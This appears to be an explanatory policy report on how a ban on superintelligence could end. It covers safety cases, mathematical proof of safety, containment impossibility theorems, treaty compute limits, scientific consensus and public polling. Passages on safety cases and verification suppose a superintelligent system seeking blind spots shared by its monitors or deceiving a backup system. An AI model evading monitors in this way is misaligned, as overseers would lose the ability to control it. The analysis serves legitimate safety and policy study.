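OpenAI, not an outside body, decided how well GPT-6.1 Astra had to perform. Jain said there was a "trade-off" in anything concerning safety and alignment. OpenAI has asked for more public control over such decisions. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called for mandatory national safety requirements based on AI systems' capabilities.

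### Safety cases

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Such an argument combines test results with other reasons for confidence. Safety-critical industries used safety cases long before AI developers became interested in them.

The developer begins with a main claim, for example that a system will not cause a catastrophe when a laboratory uses it to design medicines. The developer then breaks this into smaller claims, which might be that the system has no internet access, that two separate monitors check everything it produces, and that staff can shut it down within a minute. Evidence for these could include network audits, trials of the monitors and shutdown drills.

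Breaking a safety claim into parts that can be tested separately can greatly reduce the amount of testing. Dalrymple and colleagues describe fault trees, diagrams that engineers use to calculate how failures of individual parts combine into an accident. Suppose each of the two monitors misses at most 1 dangerous output in 100. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss the same output at most once in 10,000. By the rule of three, about 300 trials of each monitor without a miss would support the 1 in 100 figure, so 600 trials could replace the 30,000 needed to test the combined rate directly, with slightly less confidence in the result.

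This reduction depends entirely on the monitors' mistakes being independent. If the developer trained both monitors on the same data, they might share a blind spot, and the combined rate could be close to 1 in 100 again. Unlike ordinary equipment, a superintelligent system trying to get past both monitors would look for such a blind spot. A safety case is also limited to the dangers its writers have thought of, which is a serious limitation when the system is better than they are at finding new ones.

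Dalrymple and colleagues want safety cases to give quantified guarantees, and they expect these to rest partly on theory. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but better engineering theory later reduced the rate to below 0.4% per decade. They hope that a rigorous theory of how neural networks handle unfamiliar situations could similarly extend the results of limited tests. Researchers are still working on that theory, and they cannot safely learn from the failures of superintelligent systems as engineers learned from bridge collapses.

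A successful safety case would not justify lifting a ban entirely, because it would cover only a particular use under particular conditions. A safety case for a system that designs medicines in a sealed laboratory would not apply if the same system managed a company, or if thieves copied it and removed the monitors. A certifier could approve one use at a time, but to approve development in general, it would need confidence about uses that nobody had yet proposed.

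### Mathematical proof

Dalrymple and colleagues think tests alone cannot give enough assurance for very capable systems. They propose "guaranteed safe AI", in which developers would provide a mathematical guarantee with three components. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, including what is uncertain about them. A verifier checks that the system meets the specification according to the world model, and produces a certificate that others can audit.

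Suppose an AI system controls a chemical plant. The specification might require the pressure in a tank to stay below a safe limit. The world model would contain equations for the valves, pipes and heaters, and would cover a range of possible weather and operator errors. The verifier would have to show that none of the system's permitted actions could push the pressure above that limit under any of these conditions.

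*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply by a co-author of the framework, distinguishes several kinds of guarantee, not all of which rule out accidents entirely. A proof might show that something will never happen, or that its probability is at most 1%. A certifier with a numerical limit on risk could use the second result directly. A weaker proof shows only that an estimate will approach the right answer with more computing time, so at any given moment the estimate could still leave out an entire type of accident.

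Critics object that these guarantees are about the model, and that the model may be wrong. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds told supporters of the approach that "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around". They would still have to convince him that the world model matches the world, and he would prefer them to spend the time analysing specific threats. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson is also sceptical that proofs will give strong protection against major AI threats in the near term. He gives the example of NASA's Perseverance lander. Its engineers had a guarantee that the onboard software would run as designed, but no proof that the craft would land safely on Mars, or even that a defective transistor would not stop the computer.

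The co-author replies that a model can be accurate without being exact. If it states only that a temperature will stay below 50, and the real temperature always does, a proof based on that statement holds in reality even though nobody knows the precise temperature. Engineers can also monitor whether real data match the model and switch to a simpler backup system if they don't. And they can approve the AI system for a short period, then shut it down unless it passes verification again.

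These answers are convincing for the chemical plant, where engineers know which quantities matter, but much less so for superintelligence. Dalrymple and colleagues require the model to cover every future effect that is relevant to the specification. For a system that outperforms people at science and persuasion, those effects include inventions nobody has made and the reactions of everyone it talks to. A model broad enough to allow for all of them might allow for almost anything, and the verifier could then prove nothing useful. The superintelligent system would also have to be unable to disable or deceive the backup.

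Defining harm is another obstacle. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that harm and causation are hard to formalise in general, although they cite theoretical proposals for doing so. Proof therefore looks most promising where people can state precisely what they want and check the answer, as in mathematics or chip design. If a superintelligent system could affect the world only through such answers, a certifier might have a strong proof for that arrangement, but it would not show that the system would be safe if it could act in other ways.

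### Arguments that proof is impossible

Some researchers go further and claim that nobody could ever obtain the proof. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, argue that total containment of a superintelligent system is impossible in principle. Their argument builds on the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no general procedure can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. The argument has four steps:

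1. Suppose someone had a checker that could determine, for every possible program, whether running it would harm humans.
2. Take any program, and write a new one that first runs it in isolation and then, if it stops, does something harmful.
3. The new program causes harm only if the original program stops, so the checker's verdict on the new program also settles whether the original one stops.
4. The checker would therefore solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible, so no such checker can exist.

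Alfonseca and colleagues then assume that a superintelligent system could run any program, on input as complex as the state of the world. Containing it would therefore require the impossible checker.

The theorem is sound, but it doesn't rule out meeting two of the three standards. Alfonseca and colleagues write that the best case is "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate" in deciding whether a machine is harmful. A certifier who wanted a risk below 1 in 10,000, or below the risk of the ban, could accept that. Their claim also became more careful over time. The abstract of their preprint, *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016), claimed that containment was impossible, without the word "total".

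Certainty may still be possible for some systems. In *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), researchers at the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk replied that the theorem concerns a procedure for arbitrary programs, while engineers need to understand particular ones. They point out that people can prove Pythagoras' theorem even though no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement. They also question the assumption that a superintelligent system must run arbitrary programs, since its designers could build it not to.

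A certifier also doesn't need a checker that gives the right answer for every program. It could approve only the systems whose safety somebody had proved. Turing's result doesn't rule this out, because the only errors would be rejections of safe systems. The ban would continue for any system too complicated to analyse.

Alfonseca and colleagues illustrated the difficulty with an example that now supports CSER's reply. It was the busy beaver problem, a search through very simple abstract computers, called Turing machines, for the one that does the most before it stops. The problem has no general solution, and they noted that about 40 machines with five internal states remained unresolved. In 1990, the researcher Allen Brady had predicted that nobody would ever prove the five-state answer. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) has now settled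 every five-state case. It enumerates 181,385,789 machines and uses proof-checking software to determine whether each one stops. Automated methods handled all but 13 machines, which needed individual proofs, one of them almost 7,000 lines long.

But the same work also shows that particular programs become hard to analyse even at small sizes. Blanchard and colleagues believe the behaviour of some six-state machines is mathematically hard to determine. One 25-state machine stops only if Goldbach's conjecture, an open problem since 1742, is false. The standard axioms of mathematics are too weak to determine the busy beaver value for machines with 748 states.

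Current AI models are far larger and less orderly than this. Scher and colleagues note that training adjusts hundreds of billions to trillions of numerical weights, and that nobody can say with certainty why a model made a particular choice. CSER's argument is therefore more promising for systems designed to be analysed than for those that companies train today. A ban might have to last until researchers had developed a different way of building AI, and the halting problem doesn't help us estimate how long that would take.

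The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy makes the wider claim that people cannot fully control advanced AI. Alfonseca and colleagues quote his 2012 conclusion that an AI should never leave its confinement "regardless of circumstances". If he is right, no evidence could show that superintelligence would be developed "controllably", as the 2025 statement requires. He may well be right if "fully" means that control must never fail, but people don't fully control aircraft or reactors in that sense either. To show that the risk must stay above a given limit, he would need evidence about how often and how badly control fails, which the limits of computation do not provide.

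### Whether a ban lets researchers gather the evidence

A ban could stay in force because it prohibits the research needed to meet its exit condition. Ball raised this worry when he asked how existing research would proceed under the 2025 statement. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues gives the most detailed answer.

The treaty would let anyone train a system with up to 10^22 arithmetic operations without approval. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval, and larger ones would be illegal. Further training of models that existed before the treaty would be capped at 10^23. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a near-frontier model in 2025, took about 4 × 10^24. Companies could keep running their existing models on monitored chips.

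This allows a lot of safety work. Researchers could examine how existing models reach their answers, test them for deception, train small systems and develop the mathematics of verification. Scher and colleagues would restrict only research that would materially advance superintelligence or undermine the treaty's inspections. They neither list alignment research as restricted nor include it among the fields they explicitly encourage, such as medical diagnosis and climate modelling.

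The treaty restricts methods that significantly increase a general-purpose model's capabilities. Some alignment research would come close to this, since a new training method might make a model both more honest and more capable. The treaty also limits training runs above 10^22 operations to techniques on an approved list. A team could try a new alignment method on a small model without permission, but would need the treaty's technical body to approve it before trying it on a larger one. If that body were slow or suspicious, it could delay the research that an exit would depend on.

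The technical body can also make exceptions for safety evaluations, which could include training runs above the 10^24 limit. It might raise the limit tenfold for one supervised project, study the resulting system for several years, and then decide whether to go further. This would produce a better track record than experiments on small models alone. The final step would still be untested, however, and each stage would bring the project closer to the system that the treaty is meant to prevent.

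The British draft could be more restrictive in one respect, because it also bans research into automating AI development. A court might find it hard to separate such research from automated alignment research. A clause expressly protecting alignment research would help, although developers might then describe ordinary work on more capable systems as alignment research.

A 1998 Wisconsin mining law posed a similar problem of evidence. It barred the state from permitting a new mine in a sulphide ore body, which can release acid into water, until the applicant showed that a similar mine had operated for ten years without polluting. The applicant also had to show that a similar mine had been closed for ten years without polluting, since acid can keep draining after work stops. The law was far more precise than any of the AI proposals because it specified the type of harm, the type of mine to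 use for comparison and two fixed periods. Wisconsin repealed the requirement in 2017.

Wisconsin's mining ban did not stop applicants from producing evidence, because they could use mines elsewhere in the United States or in Canada. Under a worldwide ban on superintelligence, no similar system could build a ten-year record anywhere without breaking the ban. If only Britain banned superintelligence, Parliament could wait for a record from another country, but Britain would share the consequences if that country's system failed.

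## Who could certify a scientific consensus

Even if researchers gathered strong evidence that developers could build superintelligence safely, someone would still have to certify that scientists accepted the evidence. Neither the 2025 statement nor MIRI's draft treaty names anyone to do this. A certifier would need rules on who counts as an expert, what question to ask them, how much dissent to allow and how often to ask. Each of these choices can change the verdict even if scientists' views stay the same.

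### The rules a certifier would need

Researchers in machine learning, the branch of computer science behind current AI, are the obvious people to ask. But the statement's phrase "will be done" also covers institutions and incentives, on which they are not experts. A panel that added security specialists, economists and lawyers would know more about those subjects, though most of its members would have to take the technical claims on trust.

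How a certifier recruits people matters as much as their profession. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard University event. Before the event, the audience's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power was between 40% and 60%. AI researchers who answered almost the same question in 2023 gave a median of 5%. The paper attributes the gap partly to who chose to attend, so if a certifier relied on volunteers, its result might mostly reflect who had volunteered.

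Small differences in a survey question can have large effects on the answers. In a survey by the research group AI Impacts, researchers saw a 50% chance that by 2042 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date for a 50% chance was 2098, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian account of the results. The survey's organizers aren't sure why the answers are 56 years apart.

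People who write about AI risk already disagree about how much dissent a consensus can include. Scher and colleagues claim "a broad consensus in the field" that catastrophe from misaligned AI is a significant threat. Their evidence includes a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. A developer could cite the other 62% as a consensus that the risk is small.

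Surveying researchers more often raises the chance that sampling error will end a ban. Suppose the ban ends the first time two-thirds of researchers in a survey call superintelligence safe, but true support stays at 65%. A random sample of 1,500 would still reach two-thirds about 9% of the time. Over ten yearly surveys, the chance that at least one would wrongly end the ban is about 60%. Requiring two such results in a row would reduce that chance to about 6%.

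### Existing bodies that might do it

The United Nations created a scientific panel on AI in August 2025. Under the General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), it has 40 members who serve in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. Their three-year terms began in February 2026, as Minkara reports for the UN's information centre in Washington.

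The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a mandate to document where scientists agree and disagree. It reviews existing research and publishes one summary report a year. The United Nations notes that it can also write briefs on particular concerns and consult outside experts. It could therefore report that nearly all specialists trusted a certain method of controlling superintelligence. However, its reports must be "non-prescriptive", so it could not recommend lifting a ban, and its terms contain no rule for deciding when agreement amounts to a consensus. It also has to leave out military AI, so it could not assess the most advanced project if a defence ministry were running it.

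The International AI Safety Report is a similar exercise with a narrower subject. About 100 experts write it under Bengio's chairmanship, and some 30 governments nominate advisers, but the writers control the text. The report, published in full in January 2025 and February 2026, assesses what general-purpose AI can do and what risks it carries, without recommending policies. The 2025 edition recorded open disagreement about whether people might lose control of AI: some experts thought it implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it fairly unlikely but serious enough to need attention. A later edition could record that this disagreement had ended. Because Bengio signed the 2025 statement, opponents of a ban might not trust him if he found that a consensus was still missing, but he could hardly be accused of favouring industry if he found that one had formed.

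Two government institutes, Britain's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test companies' models, largely through voluntary agreements. Their staff could contribute a great deal to a safety case, but they report their own test results, not the views of the wider profession. Neither institute is a regulator, and political leaders can change their priorities. In 2025, both governments removed the word "safety" from their institute's name.

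National academies of science can rule on a wider range of questions. Since 1863, the US National Academy of Sciences has been required to report on any scientific subject when a government department asks. Congress could therefore ask it directly whether scientists agree that a method is safe. The academy appoints a committee, checks the members for conflicts of interest and sends the draft report to outside reviewers. The department that pays has no control over the findings.

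An academy can also work quickly. In 1979, nine scientists under the meteorologist Jule Charney met for a week and estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5 °C. The UN's climate panel gave the same range in 2013. But the American and Chinese academies might reach opposite conclusions about superintelligence, and each government would probably prefer its own academy's.

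A treaty's technical body would have the best access to evidence. The Coalition Technical Body in MIRI's draft would see results from monitored training runs that no academy could obtain, but its duties do not include ruling on whether a consensus exists. Drafters could add that duty in a sentence. They would also have to decide what follows from a favourable ruling, because governments may not act on one. The International Whaling Commission's scientific committee devised a cautious method for setting catch limits, but member governments have never used it to reopen commercial whaling.

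### How the climate panel divides the work

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the best-known model for turning research into a finding that governments accept. Volunteer scientists, not the IPCC's 195 member governments, draft the long chapters. Experts and governments comment on the drafts over several rounds. The authors must respond to the comments, and they also draft a short summary for policymakers.

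Government delegates then meet the lead authors, usually for about a week, and approve the summary line by line, by consensus. The authors can refuse any wording that contradicts their chapters. The delegates accept the chapters as a whole, without debating each line. If they cannot agree on part of the summary, the rules allow differing views to be recorded.

Governments can therefore weaken or delete a sentence, but they can't make the authors endorse a finding that the research doesn't support. In 1995, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait objected to draft language on whether people were changing the climate, and the delegates eventually settled on a "discernible human influence". In 2014, delegates removed charts grouping countries' emissions by income from a summary, but the charts stayed in the full report. The process is slow, but a government that has approved a sentence can't easily dismiss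 it later as the work of activists.

The same arrangement could work for superintelligence, with scientists writing an assessment and governments approving its main conclusion. Political pressure would have a different effect than in climate negotiations, where governments that dislike regulation have tried to weaken warnings. If scientists concluded that superintelligence was safe, a government that feared falling behind a rival would try to weaken that conclusion, and a single objector could delay the end of the ban.

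The IPCC's vocabulary would also need to change. The panel uses fixed terms for probability, and the strongest, "virtually certain", means at least 99%. If it were virtually certain that a system would not cause a catastrophe, the risk could still be as high as 1%, 100 times the 1 in 10,000 limit discussed earlier.

### Surveys of researchers

A survey doesn't require a panel to agree on a text. AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports the 2023 results, from 2,778 respondents. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, for the 2023 survey the group tried to write to everyone who had published at six leading venues, paid people to answer, and left extinction out of the invitation to avoid hearing only from worried researchers.

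AI Impacts ran the latest edition of its survey in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026. It sent 19,874 invitations and analysed responses from 1,580 people. The median estimate of the chance that future AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment was 10%, up from 5% in 2023. Three versions of the question drew 1,489 answers in total, averaging 18.2%. Portfolio reports that 51% of these researchers put the risk at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more.

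Suppose a certifier had to decide from these answers whether researchers agree that the risk is acceptable, with 10% as the highest acceptable risk. No sensible government would choose such a high limit, but it fits the published figures. If consensus required only that the median estimate be no higher than the limit, the ban could end, because the median is exactly 10%, but if the rule used the average, which is 18.2%, the ban would continue.

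Both rules are reasonable ways to summarise a group's opinion. The median is the middle researcher's estimate, which stays the same whether the most worried colleagues say 30% or 90%. The average does depend on their answers, and a minority with very high estimates raised it. If the first rule were reworded slightly to require most researchers to put the risk *below* 10%, the ban would continue, because only 49% did.

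The burden of proof can matter more than the formula for consensus. Suppose a consensus requires two-thirds of researchers to agree, but 49% put the risk below 10% and 51% put it at 10% or higher. They have no consensus either that the risk is small or that it is large. A ban with the 2025 statement's exit condition would therefore stay in force, but a legislature that required a consensus on danger before imposing a ban could not have imposed one.

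Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, refused to take part in the 2023 survey. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objected that many of the questions were written from the perspective of people who expect AI to destroy humanity. AI Impacts replies that researchers who had given little or no thought to smarter-than-human machines had the same median, 5%, as everyone else. This is good evidence that campaigners did not produce the result by flooding the survey, but it doesn't fully answer Dietterich's objection, since people who have thought little about a question may be the most easily influenced by its wording.

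A different question gives a different impression. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam describes a University College London survey that asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about what worried them most. Only 3% named existential risk. The two results are compatible, because someone can see a 10% chance of disaster and still worry more about misinformation this year. A certifier who knew only one of them would be misled. The London survey had a response rate of 4%, compared with 15% for AI Impacts in 2023 and about 10% in its latest edition.

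A certifier would have to ask how likely a catastrophe would be if a particular project built superintelligence with a particular method and set of safeguards, and none of these surveys included that question. An estimate of the overall risk from AI takes into account the chance that nobody builds anything dangerous, so a well-enforced ban could lower the estimate even if nobody had learned to control superintelligence. Most respondents couldn't answer the certifier's question without studying the project for weeks, which favours a panel over a mass survey.

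Another option is to give more weight to people who have predicted well, which would reward knowledge over reputation. The Forecasting Research Institute collects numerical predictions about AI from specialists, experienced forecasters and the public, and measures their accuracy, according to Insider.gr's Greek summary of a Bloomberg article. But a forecaster can build a record only on events that have happened, and skill at predicting next year's models may not carry over to the first superintelligent one.

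### Asilomar, where scientists certified themselves

Biologists once halted some of their own research, set a condition for resuming it and decided that they had met it. In July 1974, eleven American scientists led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter in *Science* on behalf of a committee of the National Academy of Sciences. They asked colleagues around the world to postpone two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The first could give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The second would insert DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, into DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria.

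The voluntary halt was to last "until the potential hazards of such recombinant DNA molecules have been better evaluated", or until there were "adequate methods" for preventing the molecules from spreading. This condition was much easier to meet than the one in the 2025 statement, because scientists could resume without knowing how dangerous the experiments were, as long as they could contain the molecules.

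In February 1975, about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. After four days they agreed, with a few dissenters, that most recombinant DNA research should go ahead under containment rules that became stricter as the estimated risk rose. The rules combined physical barriers, such as protective cabinets and sealed laboratories, with biological ones, such as bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The participants kept the most dangerous experiments off limits. In June 1976, the US National Institutes of Health turned these ideas into detailed guidelines for the researchers it funded.

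The halt had lasted about seven months. Nobody had measured the hazards well by then, and scientists were still developing the weakened bacteria that some of the rules relied on. The judgement still held up, as researchers found the risks were lower than feared and the government relaxed the guidelines within a few years. That outcome doesn't show the procedure was sound, since the people who declared the methods adequate were largely those who wanted to use them.

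Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that "scientists alone decided to impose the moratorium and scientists alone decided to lift it". He thought the issues went far beyond the scientists' technical competence and that they had made public policy in private. Journalists and a few lawyers attended the Asilomar conference, but no representatives of the general public had a say, and the organisers kept biological weapons and the alteration of human genes off the agenda. The conference might have met a condition that required broad scientific consensus, but it could not have met one that required public consent.

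Self-certification would be riskier for superintelligence. The biologists could rank their experiments by danger, start with the mildest and rely on barriers that bacteria would not try to get around. They also had fairly little money at stake in 1975, before the biotechnology industry took off.

### Objections to consensus as a test

AI companies would profit from the end of a ban, and they employ many of the people who best understand advanced models. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind has encouraged people to be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her. Excluding company researchers would remove this conflict of interest, but also much of the relevant knowledge. AI Impacts may have accidentally excluded some of them, because it draws names from venues where companies now publish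 less. A certifier could instead let company staff give evidence but not vote. It would need to be equally cautious about some safety researchers, because those whose grants depend on a ban have a reason to keep finding problems.

A demand for near-unanimity would let a few dissenters block certification. Some respondents to any large survey hold views that almost nobody shares. In a Cybernews poll of 103 AI researchers in October 2026, 5.9% thought that superintelligence already existed, according to PlayTech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. If a rule allowed only 5% dissent, six such respondents could have kept the ban in force. "Broad" consensus presumably allows more than 5% dissent. But a lone dissenter may have found a real flaw that everyone else missed. The certifier could handle both cases by requiring dissenters to publish their reasons, keeping the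 ban while a specific, testable objection remained unanswered, and counting general unease only as one vote.

Experts might also answer strategically once their answers had legal force. Someone who believed the risk was 10% but wanted to keep the ban could say 100%. If 5% of respondents did this, the average would rise by 4.5 percentage points, while the median would barely move, if at all. A median rule is therefore less vulnerable to exaggeration, though people whose true estimates are just under the limit could still affect the result by answering just above it. Named panellists who must defend their estimates in writing can exaggerate less easily than anonymous respondents, but they are easier to pressure. Boycotts are harder to prevent. If enough researchers refused to take part, as Dietterich did, either side could deny that the result represented the profession.

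The last objection is that consensus may arrive decades after the truth is available. The blog Planned Obsolescence cites the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius, who first estimated in 1896 how much human carbon dioxide emissions would warm the planet. Something like a scientific consensus took about eighty years to emerge, and the first IPCC assessment came 94 years after his estimate. Scientific institutions are slow partly by design, because they accept only evidence that can persuade people who began with different assumptions.

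The blog Planned Obsolescence expects agreement on AI risks to form faster because each new generation of models provides more evidence, and AI progress could speed up consensus. This argument is weaker for an exit condition, because a ban would stop the flow of new models and so slow the arrival of evidence. But a ban would give researchers time to finish their studies, since they could study the same models for a decade. The blog describes an experiment on whether AI tools speed up programmers that broke down within about a year, because the tools improved so much that participants no longer wanted to work without them.

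Delay would also do a different kind of harm here. Slow agreement that carbon dioxide was dangerous allowed emissions to continue, whereas slow agreement that superintelligence was safe would keep it illegal, harming people who would have benefited from it, including patients waiting for new medicines. Supporters of a ban can reasonably accept that harm if the alternative might be extinction, but the harm grows each year that the ban remains after the evidence supports lifting it.

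### Agreeing on a risk without agreeing to take it

People who agree completely about the size of a risk can still disagree about whether to accept it. In the latest AI Impacts survey, 51% of researchers put the risk of extinction or severe disempowerment at 10% or more. Yet when asked which global pace of AI development would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a faster pace and 29% the current one. If the people who answered the two questions were similar, at least 14% saw a risk that high and still did not prefer a slower pace. Some of them may have expected great benefits or thought that delay was also dangerous.

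SMARTmania reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of human extinction at 10% or more and calls that figure absurdly high, but stays at the company because he believes his work reduces the danger. A colleague with the same estimate might resign. More data about AI systems wouldn't settle their disagreement, because it is partly about what it is acceptable to do when everyone else bears the risk.

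Climate negotiators had to make this distinction. In their 1992 convention, governments promised to prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate. The IPCC described the likely effects of different amounts of warming but left governments to judge which counted as dangerous. Governments chose a limit themselves, and in the 2015 Paris Agreement they promised to hold warming well below 2 °C.

The word "safely" in the 2025 statement combines two judgements: how large the risk is and how much risk is acceptable. If a certifier had to make both, its members' values would affect a finding that they presented as science. A legislature could avoid this by setting the limit in advance and asking the scientists only whether the risk was below it. Under California's 1976 restriction on new nuclear plants, the California Energy Commission also makes a factual finding, on whether a technology for disposing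 of the waste exists. A limit for superintelligence would be harder to choose, because legislators would have to write into law the chance of human extinction they would accept.

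## What would count as public consent

Legislators who had to decide how much risk of human extinction to accept could ask the public. The 2025 statement requires something like this in its second condition, "strong public buy-in". Drafters would have to decide whom to ask, what threshold to apply, and whether the public could later withdraw its consent.

### Four ways to ask

Opinion polls are the least binding method. A polling company surveys one or two thousand people who resemble the wider population and publishes the percentages. No threshold applies unless a law sets one. People can withdraw their consent in the next poll, which would be a problem if support reached 60%, a company began training a superintelligent system, and support then fell to 45%.

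Deliberative polls and citizens' assemblies give a smaller group time to learn about the question. In a deliberative poll, organisers survey a random sample, then survey the same people again after they have studied briefing papers, questioned experts and talked in small groups. Members of a citizens' assembly usually meet over several weekends and vote on recommendations.

Governments rarely promise to follow a citizen panel's decision, but South Korea's did in 2017, when it halted work on two nuclear reactors and asked 471 citizens whether to finish them. In an initial survey of about 20,000 people, 37% wanted the reactors finished, 28% wanted them abandoned and the rest were undecided. After a month of study and a three-day meeting, 59.5% of the 471 voted to finish them, and construction resumed. The panel then dissolved, so it could not have withdrawn its consent if new evidence had appeared.

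In a legislature, elected members vote, usually by simple majority, and can change the law directly. A later legislature can reverse their decision. The drawback is that people elect representatives on many issues at once. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reported that AI came last among 13 issues that 1,502 registered American voters said they cared about. A member of Congress could probably vote to lift a ban against constituents' wishes and lose few votes over it.

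A referendum puts one question to every eligible voter, and a majority of the votes cast normally decides it. In 1978, Austrians voted by 50.5% to 49.5% against starting up a finished nuclear plant at Zwentendorf, and it never opened. Oregon has required a statewide vote on new nuclear plants since 1980, and Swiss voters imposed a moratorium on genetically modified crops in 2005. Voters can withdraw their consent only if someone calls another referendum.

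A minimum turnout would make a referendum a better test of "strong" support, but it can reward opponents of lifting the ban for not voting. Suppose 45% of the electorate would vote to lift the ban and 20% would vote to keep it. If both groups voted, the ban would end, but with a minimum turnout of 50%, the smaller group could keep the ban by staying at home.

### The poll published with the 2025 statement

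A polling company questioned 2,000 American adults online for the Future of Life Institute between 29 September and 5 October 2025. The poll's margin of error was 2.2 percentage points. According to Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), respondents first read a description of "superhuman AI" as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks". They also read that several companies intend to build it, that supporters expect enormous benefits and that critics warn of extreme risks.

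The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) contrasts the 64% of respondents who want a halt with the 5% who support fast, unregulated development. The 64% combines two answers, which Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports separately. About 30% thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, and 34% would allow it only after confirmation that people can control it and make it safe. In the press release, Hardin did not mention the "never" group and described the whole 64% as wanting to wait for scientific agreement.

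The 30% want an unconditional ban, like the permanent one that Sanders and Casar propose, and only the 34% want a ban with a safety test. The answer the 34% chose mentions confirmation without specifying who would provide it, so it isn't clear that they would trust a consensus of scientists.

The 5% figure also understates the other side, because it counts only people who want superhuman AI "as quickly as possible". Bryson Gillette classes 16% of respondents as "bought in", a group that also includes those who would let companies develop the technology through normal business processes. Another 16% were ambiguous. The fairer comparison is therefore 64% to 16%. When Tegmark claimed that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence, he included people who were ambiguous, undecided or content with ordinary commercial development.

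If scientists confirmed that superintelligence was safe and the 34% then joined the 16% who already supported it, support would be roughly 50%. If everyone in the ambiguous group joined too, it would reach about 66%, just short of two-thirds. People may not behave as their answers suggest, but meeting the scientific condition would not automatically meet the condition of public consent.

In a separate question, 64% supported an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until someone proves it safe, and 73% supported "slow, heavily regulated" development. These add up to 137%, so at least 37% of respondents supported both, although one policy would stop the work and the other would let it continue. When people can approve several policies, majority support for one doesn't show that they prefer it to the others.

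### How wording changes the answer

The clearest evidence on how question wording affects support comes from AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June survey of 1,007 likely American voters from online opt-in panels. Voters were asked about a ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe. The ban won easily when the only alternative was no regulation, but lost by 45 points to mandatory safety standards. Yet 82% of the same voters agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control.

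Part of the difference arises because the ban covered every system more powerful than today's, so a voter could reject it and still want to prohibit superintelligence. People also tend to agree with statements that pollsters read to them. But in the same survey, support for banning local data centres was 57% when the alternative was centres with no AI rules, and 38% when it was centres with safety rules. The ban was worded identically both times, so this comparison isolates the effect of the alternative.

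Other polls show majorities for a range of restrictions. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports a 2025 survey of 1,509 American adults, and *AI Safety Toplines* (2025), from the advocacy group Demand Progress, covers 2,000. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* describes a September 2026 Data for Progress poll. That same month, the company Public First surveyed over 2,000 people in each of six countries for Politico, according to Irtafax's Ukrainian report *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026).

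| Poll | Proposal | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute | Temporary ban on more powerful AI, or no regulation | 63% | 17% |
| AI Policy Institute | The same ban, or mandatory standards | 21% | 66% |
| AI Policy Institute | No smarter-than-human AI until companies can demonstrate control | 82% | 8% |
| Verasight | Pause on AI that outperforms humans at most tasks, until there are stronger regulations | 67% | 16% |
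| Demand Progress | Companies must prove systems safe before release | 76% | 12% |
| Data for Progress | Temporary pause on advanced AI and permanent ban on superintelligence | 68% | 25% |
| Public First, six countries | Pause further development, or continue for the benefits | 45–51% | 31–40% |

Data for Progress found 68% support for the Sanders-Casar proposal, but this probably overstates support for a ban with no exit. The question combined the permanent ban with a temporary pause, so people who wanted only the pause had to accept or reject both. A year earlier, only 30% had chosen "never" when the Future of Life Institute's poll offered it as a separate answer. Opinion may have hardened between the two polls, but probably not enough to explain the whole 38-point difference.

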